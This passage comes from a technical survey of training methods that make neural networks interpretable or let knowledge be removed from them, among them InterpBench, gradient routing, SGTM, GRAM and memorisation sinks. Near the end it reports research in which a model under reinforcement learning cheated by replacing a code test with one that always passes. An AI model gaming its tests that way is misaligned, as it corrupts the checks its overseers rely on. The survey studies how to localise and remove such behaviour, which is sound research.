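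*InterpBench* uses the Tracr transformer as the program. Gupta and colleagues trained a new transformer to match it, assigning the program's variables to attention heads, which move information between tokens, and to MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately. They gave each layer up to four heads, so that some heads had no part in the program. The collection has 86 small networks. Most do simple jobs such as removing repeated tokens, and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2. The new weights are much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's are.

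The main evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based networks. Swapping any single unassigned component changed at most 9% of the outputs, and usually none. Without the strictness penalty, several unassigned components had large effects.

Other kinds of ablation gave less clear-cut results. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, setting a typical unassigned component to zero changed 75% of the outputs. The training allows unassigned components to contribute a constant, which may explain this result. For example, a unit that always outputs 2 passes every swap test, but zeroing it lowers the sum by 2.

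When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unassigned components at once with their average activations, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks and was 0% and 52.5% on the two tasks with numerical answers. A constant contribution from these components cannot explain these results, because averaging would preserve it. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations together can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Even so, the results suggest that the unassigned components vary with the input and matter together, although replacing any one of them alone seems harmless.

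Training had penalised the unassigned components only one at a time. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that this could encourage backup behaviour, in which two unassigned heads hold copies of a value and a later block discards whichever copy looks wrong. They therefore swap a random subset of the unassigned components at every step, half of them on average. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 networks they added after the main evaluation.

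They used the original 16 to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes each connection that can be replaced with little effect, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits identified by hand, had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect, did badly, but a refined version of it was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

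The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap was correct. Small gradients put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each network also performs only one task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several circuits to run through the same MLP, hoping to produce polysemantic units, but did not get to test whether they had.

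Researchers still use the benchmark because they have few alternatives. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained one network to recognise circuits in others. It identified the right connections in 16 unseen cases with a median AUC of 0.946. To get enough examples, they applied strict training to 30 more programs, but only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check. Training can also be slow for such small models. For *MIB*, researchers trained a transformer with six layers of four heads to implement their own version of the GPT-2 circuit, which took 70 hours on an H100, a processor designed for large-scale AI.

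### Does the alignment hold on new inputs?

The guarantee at zero loss covers every pair of inputs, but researchers can train on only a few of them. For the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues sampled about a million of the 250 billion swaps their training set allows. Swap accuracy still stayed near 100% on evaluation sentences chosen to be difficult. However, the digit network trained with same-position swaps had a swap accuracy of 99.5% on the training data and 16.9% on the test data. A high score on familiar inputs is therefore poor evidence about unfamiliar ones. Gupta and colleagues likewise expect the strictness penalty to hold only for the kind of inputs used in training.

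According to *PLOT* (2026), high swap accuracy supports an alignment on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes looking for the subsets of inputs on which every swap succeeds, instead of reporting one average. An average of 95% could mean occasional errors across all kinds of input or complete failure on one kind, and only the second would show where the program is wrong.

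Researchers must also decide how much freedom to allow when matching a network to a program. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for the warning that a successful match proves less under some alignments. This is mainly a problem for people who search for an alignment after training, as Saha and colleagues did with their matrices. It affects interchange intervention training less, because the researcher chooses the units before training.

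### Where the program comes from

The method's main limit is that someone has to know the program, though it need not cover every step. In the digit task, the program looks up each digit's label, and the network learns how to recognise handwriting. But the researcher must be able to calculate what the output should be after any swap, which is easy for sums but infeasible for most of what a language model writes.

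Medicine already has some programs that a network can be trained to follow. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used a simulator of blood sugar in type 1 diabetes and assigned each of its 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach, to a separate module of their network. The typical error in predicting glucose was about 16 mg/dL lower than with ordinary training at 30 minutes after a meal and 23 mg/dL lower at 45 minutes, with smaller gains later. The test patients were simulated too, so the experiment shows that the network learned the simulator better but gives little evidence about real patients. They also had to remove two feedback loops from the simulator to fit it to their network, and they warn that the training will impose an incorrect program as readily as a correct one.

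Another network can take the program's place. In Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger and his colleagues describe using swaps to train a small language model to imitate a larger one, with parts of the two models matched to each other. *CAuSE* (2025) applies the same kind of loss to produce explanations of classifiers that handle both images and text. This avoids writing a program by hand, but the matched units have only whatever meaning the imitated network's units had.

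*Programmable Semantic Interventions* also relaxes the requirement, by using only the program's output after an intervention and ignoring its variables and internal structure, though someone still has to supply that output. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a learner disturbs parts of a network and predicts the consequences, without using a program. This could reveal which parts are critical or redundant, but it doesn't let a researcher decide in advance what any part will do.

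## How can gradient masks decide which units learn from which data?

Gradient routing uses labels on the training data, such as which documents are about biology, to decide which parts of the network may learn from each example. These labels are much easier to produce than the program that interchange intervention training needs, which nobody can write for a subject such as biology. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Gradient Routing*, partly as a way to remove knowledge by deleting the units that learned it.

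### One training step with a mask

Suppose a network has two units, h1 = w1x and h2 = w2x, and the output y = v1h1 + v2h2. The input x and all four weights are 1, so y = 2. The target t is 4 and the loss is ½(y − t)², whose derivative with respect to y is y − t = −2. The gradient for each v is (y − t)h = −2, and the gradient for each w is (y − t)vx = −2. A training step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × (−2) from every weight, which raises all four to 1.2 and the output to 2.88.

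Suppose a researcher wants only h1 to learn from this example. Training calculates gradients backwards, from the loss to the output, then to the units and their incoming weights. The researcher can mask the activation h2, which stops the calculation there. The gradient for w2 becomes 0, but v2 lies between h2 and the output, so its gradient is still −2. The researcher can instead mask the parameters, by finishing the calculation and then setting the gradients for both w2 and v2 to 0.

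| Mask | Gradients for w1 and v1 | Gradient for w2 | Gradient for v2 | Output after the step | Output after deleting h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2.88 | 1.44 |
| Activation h2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2.64 | 1.20 |
| Parameters w2 and v2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 1.00 |

Before the step, deleting h1 would have left an output of 1. After the step, deleting h1 still leaves an output of 1 only if the parameter mask was used. With the activation mask, part of what the network learned from the example remains in v2 after h1 is deleted.

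The masks also affect earlier layers differently. If x came from an earlier layer, its gradient would be (y − t)(v1w1 + v2w2) = −4. Masking h2 changes this to −2, while masking the parameters leaves it at −4.

Cloud and colleagues write the general rule as a routed derivative. For any quantity a in the network, it is

∂̃L/∂̃a = Σ α(a, b) · ∂̃L/∂̃b · ∂b/∂a,

where L is the loss and the sum covers every quantity b that the network calculates directly from a. The researcher chooses the factors α for each example. If they are all 1, the result is the ordinary gradient. A factor of 0 blocks learning along that path, and a negative factor reverses it, so that the weights change in the direction that increases the loss.

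The code needs one extra line per layer. If a is the layer's activation and m is the mask, the layer passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a).

The stop operation, called detach() in the PyTorch library, returns its input unchanged, but training treats the result as a constant. The sum therefore always equals a, so the network's output doesn't change, but the gradient is multiplied by m. This line masks activations, so weights such as v2 can still learn.

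### An encoding in two halves

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder, in which an encoder compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 activations and a decoder rebuilt the image from them. Masks restricted training on the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 activations, and training on the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. The loss also penalised large activations and correlations between the two halves.

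To check the split, they trained new decoders, called certificates, to rebuild every digit from one half of the encoding while the encoder stayed fixed. This is a decoding test with a fairly powerful probe. The table gives the certificate's average error per pixel from only the half meant for digits 5 to 9.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.09 |
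| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties, one decoder per group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Only on 5–9, without penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only on 5–9, with a penalty on large activations | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Routing with penalties worked well. The certificate produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so it had learned almost nothing that distinguishes them.

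The fifth row shows why the penalties matter. That autoencoder never saw a digit below 5 during training, yet its encoding described those digits as accurately as any other, presumably because all digits are made of similar strokes. A gradient mask controls which examples a unit learns from but not what information it carries, so keeping information exclusive to particular units requires some further pressure. In this experiment, the penalty on large activations provided that pressure by discouraging the encoder from passing on more information than it needed.

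Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it requires heavy penalties. They obtained a similar split in a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, but its accuracy fell significantly, and brief checks suggested that the routing was the cause.

### One token in one dimension

Cloud and colleagues next trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the model had to predict "California", masks let the gradient flow through only one dimension of its hidden state in layers 6 to 18. After training, they looked for the tokens whose output weights were most closely aligned with that dimension. "California" came first, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento were also near the top, although the masks had never applied to them. Adding a number to this dimension made the model write about California.

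The labels for this experiment take almost no effort to produce, since a computer can find every occurrence of one word. But the dimension is not exclusive to California, and steering doesn't test whether it holds everything the model learned about California.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate to remove a whole topic from a model. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories, about a fifth of which mention trees, forests or woodland. Those stories were the forget data, which the final model should handle badly. The rest were the retain data, which it should still handle well.

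"Expand" adds 64 units to the MLP in each of the first five layers. "Route" trains the model from scratch, with masks on the original units in those layers. The mask factor for each token depends on how typical the token is of the forget stories. For "tree", which appears only in forget stories, the factor is −0.75, so the original units learn to predict it worse. For "bird", which is about four times as common in forget stories as in the others, the factor is roughly 0.27. "Ablate" deletes the added units and then trains the model very briefly on 64 retain stories to repair some of the damage.

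Cloud and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a new model without the labelled forget stories. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) starts with a model trained on everything and trains it further to scramble its activations on forget data. The third trains a model with DEMix layers, which have one MLP for labelled forget stories and another for everything else, then deletes the first MLP.

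When every forget story was labelled, data filtering best resisted retraining on 64 forget stories, while RMU lost most of its effect. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as RMU after a correction for its general damage to the model. But when some forget stories were unlabelled, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more than data filtering did. A control model that went through the same expansion and deletion without routing barely changed, so the routing was responsible for the removal.

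The drawback was a higher loss on retain stories, which grew with the amount of data routed. Text samples also suggest that the deletion damaged the model's language. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained only on retain stories wrote a coherent story in which the oak goes shopping for thread. The ablated model continued the same opening with "So one day it got a yummy." A high loss on forget data can therefore come from damaged language ability as well as from missing knowledge.

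The same problem appears in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational text, so the units were clearly used for much more than virology. After 32 training steps on general text and 20 on two virology passages, the loss was only 0.03 above its original value on general text but still 0.18 above it on virology. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement gave almost the same figure for virology, 0.17, so the routing had affected more than the words on the list. But training on two repeated passages is a weak attempt at restoring the model's virology knowledge, which may explain part of the gap.

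### How unlabelled examples end up in the same region

Data filtering misses a forget story that nobody has labelled, so the model learns from it. Expand, Route, Ablate also trains on the unlabelled story without a mask, but deleting the added units removes much of what the model learned from it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They attribute it to features that labelled examples create in the chosen region, which also help to predict similar unlabelled examples. This leaves less error on those examples for the rest of the network to learn from.

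The two-unit network shows how this could work. Suppose we train it on labelled examples, with h2's parameters masked, until h1 contributes 3 to the output. The output is then 3 + 1 = 4, which is correct. If we then train on an unlabelled example of the same kind, the error is zero, so every gradient is zero and h2 learns nothing, even without a mask. Deleting h1 still lowers the output to 1.

Absorption therefore requires the region to be active on unlabelled examples. If h1 were switched off in the two-unit network, the output would be 1 and the error −3, and h2 would learn to produce the answer by itself. The DEMix model switches off its forget MLP on unlabelled examples. This is consistent with the experiment, where deleting that MLP failed to remove the topic unless every forget story had a label.

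Absorption also occurred in a network that learned by trial and error to move through a small grid towards a diamond or a ghost. Cloud and colleagues could identify the square the network had reached in only some episodes, and they used those episodes to train a separate module for each goal. When they could inspect 5% of squares, the diamond module alone performed about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

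### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, replaced the activation masks with parameter masks and applied them in every layer. Their method is called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In each layer, it reserves a few attention heads and MLP units for forget data. The weights into and out of them are the forget parameters, and nearly all the others are retain parameters. SGTM also divides the training data into three classes:

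| Training data | During the calculation of the output | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | All parameters are active | Forget parameters only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All parameters are active | All |
| Confidently labelled as retain data | Forget parameters are set to zero | Retain parameters only |

The last class trains the rest of the network to work without the region that the researcher plans to delete. After training, SGTM permanently sets the forget parameters to zero.

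The first experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. The model had 64 million parameters, and Shilov and colleagues reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 MLP units in each layer. They withheld the labels from a varying share of the Spanish stories. Whenever any labels were missing, SGTM removed more Spanish than either data filtering or the 2024 version of gradient routing. Its loss on English was lower than gradient routing's but higher than filtering's. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed nearly as much Spanish as a perfect filter, but its English was only about as good as a filtered model's four fifths of the way through training.

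Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to match the SGTM model's loss on Spanish. When SGTM trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the ordinary model needed 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. SGTM's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and in the largest it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

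These figures may be too low. In most of their experiments, Shilov and colleagues adjusted the models' output probabilities after ablation, because deleting units can make some tokens extremely improbable, which exaggerates the loss. They did not make this adjustment when measuring leakage. If deleting units inflated the loss on Spanish in this way, the measure would count the extra loss as knowledge the model never acquired. The trend with size is encouraging, but even the largest model in that comparison is very small by current standards.

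Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with correct labels, ran new text through it without masks, and measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. In the forget parameters, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients than English text did, while in the retain parameters the difference was small. Absorption therefore seems real, but the size of a gradient doesn't show what the model learns from it, and they suggest that its direction matters too.

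### Biology in Wikipedia

Spanish is a favourable case because, as Armstrong and colleagues found, ordinary training already gives languages largely separate units. They found no such separation for academic subjects, so biology articles in English are a harder test. The labels for these articles are also imperfect, since an article on medicine may contain plenty of biology.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled 3.7% of the text as biology, and they reserved one attention head and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table gives each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with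 38% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. Its penalty on general knowledge is 6% in the paper's introduction and 5% elsewhere. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the computing power saved on biology went to training on other articles. The older version of gradient routing was far less efficient. Its final losses were about the same as those a weakly filtered model reached a fifth of the way through training.

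The main SGTM model never learned biology well. Even before ablation, with the forget parameters still active, it had a penalty of 85% on the subject, which suggests that SGTM does not simply move biology into a chosen place. A looser version, with 256 reserved MLP units per layer and fewer masked parameters, reduced this penalty to 30%, but ablation then raised it to only 88%. These results suggest a trade-off between how well a region performs its function and how thoroughly deleting the region removes that function. This matters if a developer wants to give trusted users the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. GRAM and GRAFT extend that idea to several domains, each with a removable module.

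Retraining gives the best evidence that the models' knowledge of biology was removed and not merely suppressed. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
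| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took as long to recover as a model that had never trained on the biology articles or those on related subjects. But SGTM began with a higher loss on general knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general loss. SGTM then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's loss on biology fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

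These results all come from measuring loss in small models. Shilov and colleagues say that their models are too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, and that removing knowledge from a model would not stop a user from supplying it in a prompt.

### Repeated text

Language models can memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, which creates privacy and copyright problems. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to use masks to confine this memorisation to chosen units, with a less favourable result. They trained a model with about 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. The masks let the repeated stories train only the memorisation units in each MLP, and the other stories train only the general units.

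The model learned more slowly than one trained normally and ended with a much higher loss on new stories, even with all its units active. Deleting the memorisation units raised this loss further, and by more as training went on.

The first problem arose because the masks kept the general units from learning anything from repeated stories, which made up 39% of the stories the model saw in training. A model can learn grammar and vocabulary from these stories as well as their own wording.

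Ghosal and colleagues attribute the second problem to co-adaptation. The memorisation units stay active on ordinary stories, so the general units learn to depend on them. As with absorption, if h1 contributes 3 to an output that should be 4, h2 learns to supply only 1. This is useful when the example is about a topic the researcher wants to remove, but harmful when it is ordinary English, because deleting h1 then leaves an output of 1 instead of 4.

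They prove a version of this for a simple linear network. If f_d is the network after deletion and f̂ is one that never saw the memorised example, then

‖f_d(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≥ Nγ(1 − γ)ᴺc²‖x‖,

where γ is the learning rate, N is the number of steps since the memorised example, and c is the smallest similarity between any two inputs. The deleted network therefore differs from one that never saw the example, even though the example changed only the deleted weights. The right-hand side grows for about 1/γ steps and then shrinks, so the theorem does not establish that the difference keeps growing, as it did in the experiment.

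Memorisation sinks change which units are active instead of masking gradients. About 70% of the units in each MLP are always active and learn from every story, and the rest form a pool. Each story's identifying number selects 30% of the pool, and those same units are active whenever that story appears. General patterns occur in many stories, so training keeps reinforcing them in the shared units. The exact wording of a story occurs only in that story, so training on other stories tends to overwrite it in the shared units. The story's assigned pool units are active less often, so they preserve the wording better, which leaves less for the shared units to relearn. Because the active pool units change from story to story, the shared units are also less likely to depend on any particular one.

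After training, Ghosal and colleagues delete the whole pool. In the small experiment, the loss on new stories was then about the same as after ordinary training, while the loss on repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of its value in a model that had not memorised them. They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and repeated stories. Deletion closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, but some memorisation remained in the shared units. The method also depends on recognising repeated text. It still worked when 10% of the identifying numbers were wrong, but much less well at 50%.

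The failure of gradient masks here is consistent with the results for SGTM, because the tasks and methods differ. A model can learn English without Spanish stories, but the repeated stories came from the same source as the text the model was supposed to handle well. SGTM also lets unlabelled data, which included 90% of the non-biology text in the Wikipedia experiment, train every parameter. It switches off the forget parameters on some retain data, which should reduce co-adaptation directly. In the two-unit network, switching off h1 for an ordinary example leaves an error of −3, so h2 learns to produce the whole answer.

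How much each difference matters is unclear, because neither paper tests SGTM on repeated text. Shilov and colleagues tested a variant they consider close to memorisation sinks, which removed biology less efficiently than SGTM or either filter. But that variant reserved the same units for all biology articles, so it lacked the changing selection of units that Ghosal and colleagues use to prevent co-adaptation.

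## Can each domain be given its own removable module?

SGTM reserves one region of a model for one kind of data, but a developer may need several such regions. One customer might need a model with knowledge of virology, another a model with knowledge of computer security, and most might need neither. With data filtering, the developer must train a separate model for each version. The developer could instead give each domain its own module within a single model and switch modules on or off for each customer.

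DEMix layers, which Gururangan and co-workers published in 2022, are an early design of this kind. Each layer contains equally sized MLPs called experts, one for each domain. Text from a domain passes only through that domain's expert, while all text trains the parameters outside the experts. The weakness of this design is that each expert has to learn grammar and common vocabulary separately, and the expert for a small domain has only a few documents to learn them from.

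### A shared core with small modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, keep one large MLP in each layer that is active for all text. They add a much smaller MLP beside it for each domain. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. If the large MLP has number 1 and the small ones have numbers 2 to N, the layer's output is

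h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where Eᵢ is the i-th MLP and mᵢ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The large MLP is always on. A domain's module consists of its small MLPs in all the layers. The rest of the model, including the large MLPs and all the attention heads, is the core.

Labels on the training text determine which parameters are active and which ones learn. Two probabilities, p_cr and p_as, add an element of chance:

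| Training text | How often | Active | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 − p_cr | Core | Core |
| General | p_cr | Core and one random module | Both |
| Domain i | 1 − p_as | Core and module i | Module i |
| Domain i | p_as | Core and module i | Both |

Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve L(s) to its loss after s training steps. If another model reaches a loss of ℓ on some domain and the ordinary model's final loss is ℓ₀, the other model's ratio is

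L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ₀).

A ratio of 0.6 means that the ordinary model reached the same loss 60% of the way through its training. The compute penalty for SGTM expresses the same idea, and would be 40% here. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a low ratio can correspond to a small difference in loss. For example, if the loss were proportional to s^(−0.1), a model with a ratio of 0.5 would have a loss only 7% above the ordinary model's.

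The probability p_as determines how well the modules isolate their domains. Roland and colleagues varied it in a small model trained on children's stories, with a module for each of four topics. The table gives compute ratios for the two extremes:

| p_as | General stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module off | Topic, module off, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
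| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With p_as at 1, each topic has its own units, which are active for every story on that topic. But removing them reduces performance only slightly, and brief retraining brings it almost back to that of the ordinary model, because the core has learned the topic as well. Giving a topic its own module therefore doesn't guarantee that only the module learns it, since nothing in the architecture stops the shared parameters from learning the same thing. Lowering p_as improves the isolation but makes the model worse at everything, because the core learns less from the topic stories.

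The other probability, p_cr, controls how much the core depends on the modules. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never been active on general stories during training. With p_cr at 1, some module was always on during training, and the core's score without any module fell to 0.79. The core had co-adapted with the modules, the same problem that made gradient masks fail on repeated text. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored about 0.93 with or without a module.

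### Removing a story topic

The main story experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and two million stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, each had their own module, and the other 44 formed the general data. Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.3 and p_cr to 0.5. They tested the model with each module on alone and with all four off. Data filtering required five separate models for the same five cases.

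They also compared GRAM with three other ways of adding or removing a topic. The first two start with a model trained only on general stories. For each topic, one adds a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed, and the other trains a full copy of the model. The third, MaxEnt, takes a model trained on everything and trains it further to make its predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible. For the retraining test, they trained each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each removed topic.

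| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scores very close to data filtering in every column. DEMix has the lowest score on removed topics, but only because it scores poorly on everything. It did no better on a topic with that topic's expert than without it. Roland and colleagues attribute these results to the lack of a shared MLP, so each expert has to learn basic language from limited data. That explanation fits the four topic experts better than the general expert, which learned from 44 of the 48 topics and still scored only 0.25.

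The filtered models' score of 0.78 on removed topics is important for judging how complete a removal is. These models never trained on stories labelled with those topics, yet they handled them as well as the ordinary model did more than three quarters of the way through training. A story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story, and the core of a GRAM model has to learn that language for general stories.

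So a module that shares a core with the rest of the model cannot be complete for a function as broad as "predicting stories about aliens". At best, it can be complete for what the model learns only from the alien stories. A filtered model is a sensible standard for this narrower function, since it shows how well a model can do without training on them. By that standard, GRAM removed the topics almost completely, before and after retraining.

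Even then, equal losses do not show that the core learned nothing from the topic stories. With p_as at 0.3, those stories updated the core 30% of the time. The module was active during those updates, so it may already have corrected most of the error that the core would otherwise have learned from. The core also prepares the module's inputs and processes its outputs. It keeps these abilities after the module is deleted, and they could help someone train a replacement.

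Isolation got slightly worse with more topics. Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the topics' total share of the training text at 20%. Scores stayed around 0.88 on general stories and around 0.9 on kept topics. Scores on removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, rising slightly as each topic's share of the text shrank.

### Virology, security, nuclear physics and Lisp

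Children's stories are an easy test because they are short and simple, and every one has a correct label. In a more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. The four domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each domain supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the specialised ones, so that a module could not appear useful just by learning the format of scientific papers.

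GRAM again matched data filtering closely on general text, kept domains and removed domains. It needed one training run instead of five, and each module widened the MLPs by only 10%. Removing a module raised the loss mainly on a small number of tokens specific to its domain. Turning a module up gradually from zero to full strength restored its domain's performance and left performance on general text unchanged. This is good evidence of exclusivity. When Cloud and colleagues deleted their virology units, by contrast, the loss rose more on general text than on virology.

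In the retraining test, an attacker had about 500,000 tokens from each removed domain (1.3% of what the full model had seen) and could train on them for up to 200 passes. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all resisted retraining well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

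LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test, and they have an advantage in principle because the base model is trained only on general data and then stays fixed. Labelled virology papers can never update it. With GRAM, those papers update the core half the time at the setting used here. The shape of the module seems to matter little. In models with 100 million parameters, small MLPs and LoRA adapters gave similar results as modules, both with GRAM and when the modules were trained after the base model. The results depended more on which data trained which parameters, and when.

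GRAM worked better than LoRA when several domains were on at once. With all four GRAM modules active, virology performance was the same as with the virology module alone, although the model had never trained with all four on. LoRA's performance got worse in every category when all the adapters were active. If modules combine this well in general, one training run with four modules provides 16 versions of a model. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM has this advantage.

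### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM also had an advantage when half of the training text had no label. For unlabelled text, Roland and colleagues kept the core and every module active and let all of them learn. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text. In models with 400 million parameters, the score on removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA.

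Absorption is the likely cause of the difference. Deleting the modules could also have damaged the model in general, because all of them were active on half of the text, but this cannot explain much of the difference. GRAM still scored 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

Roland and colleagues chose the missing labels at random. A real classifier would be more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a forum post about viruses that doesn't read like a scientific paper. The virology module might not respond to such a post either, and then the core would learn from it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open problem in their blog post on the method.

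They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. In each, they kept virology and removed the other three domains. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratios of all three methods on the removed domains fell as the models grew. The proposed explanation is that small models mostly learn general language, which transfers to every domain, whereas a larger share of what big models learn from specialised text applies only to that domain, so they fall further behind without it.

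This result is encouraging for access control, but it is relative. In absolute terms, according to the blog post, the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones. Resistance to retraining also improved with size, partly because the attacker's data stayed at 500,000 tokens, which was about a fifth of a domain's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's unusually high virology score at 5 billion parameters probably reflects its settings.

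All of these results are measurements of loss, and none of the models had received the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop GRAM, has not applied it to its production models.

NULLs, a concurrent method from Ghosal and colleagues, who also developed memorisation sinks, isolates much smaller units of knowledge. It uses sparse masks to confine many individual facts to removable parameters. Roland and colleagues say the main difference is that GRAM also limits how often the data to be removed can update the shared parameters.

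### Removing a behaviour

The same approach can confine a behavior instead of knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They tested their method, GRAFT, on Qwen3-8B, which had to solve arithmetic puzzles by completing a piece of code and could cheat by replacing the code's test with one that always passes.

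Ward and colleagues froze the original model and added two adapters of equal size, "retain" and "forget", to every MLP. Attempts flagged as cheating updated only the forget adapter, and all other attempts updated both. They also trained the model on separate coding problems that did not allow cheating, with only the retain adapter switched on.

With both adapters on, the trained model cheated by replacing the test in up to 38% of its attempts. With the forget adapter removed, it hardly ever cheated. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both adapters, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after they removed the forget adapter. Both versions had the same two adapters, so the separation came from the routing.

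A similar effect appeared in the larger Qwen3-32B, which was trained on recorded coding sessions that included cheating. With the adapter removed, it never cheated, even when a prompt encouraged it to, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions. In these experiments, the model picked up the behaviour late, on top of a frozen network. Deleting an adapter removes only what that adapter learned, so the method is less useful for behaviour the original model already has.

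### When the model chooses the module

In GRAM and GRAFT, a classifier or people decide which module learns from each example. In a mixture of experts, a router usually makes this choice. The router is a small part of the network that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. This gives each input a traceable path through the network, which Gao and colleagues regard as a route to interpretability. The path identifies only which experts were active, not what they contributed or whether other experts could have done the same.

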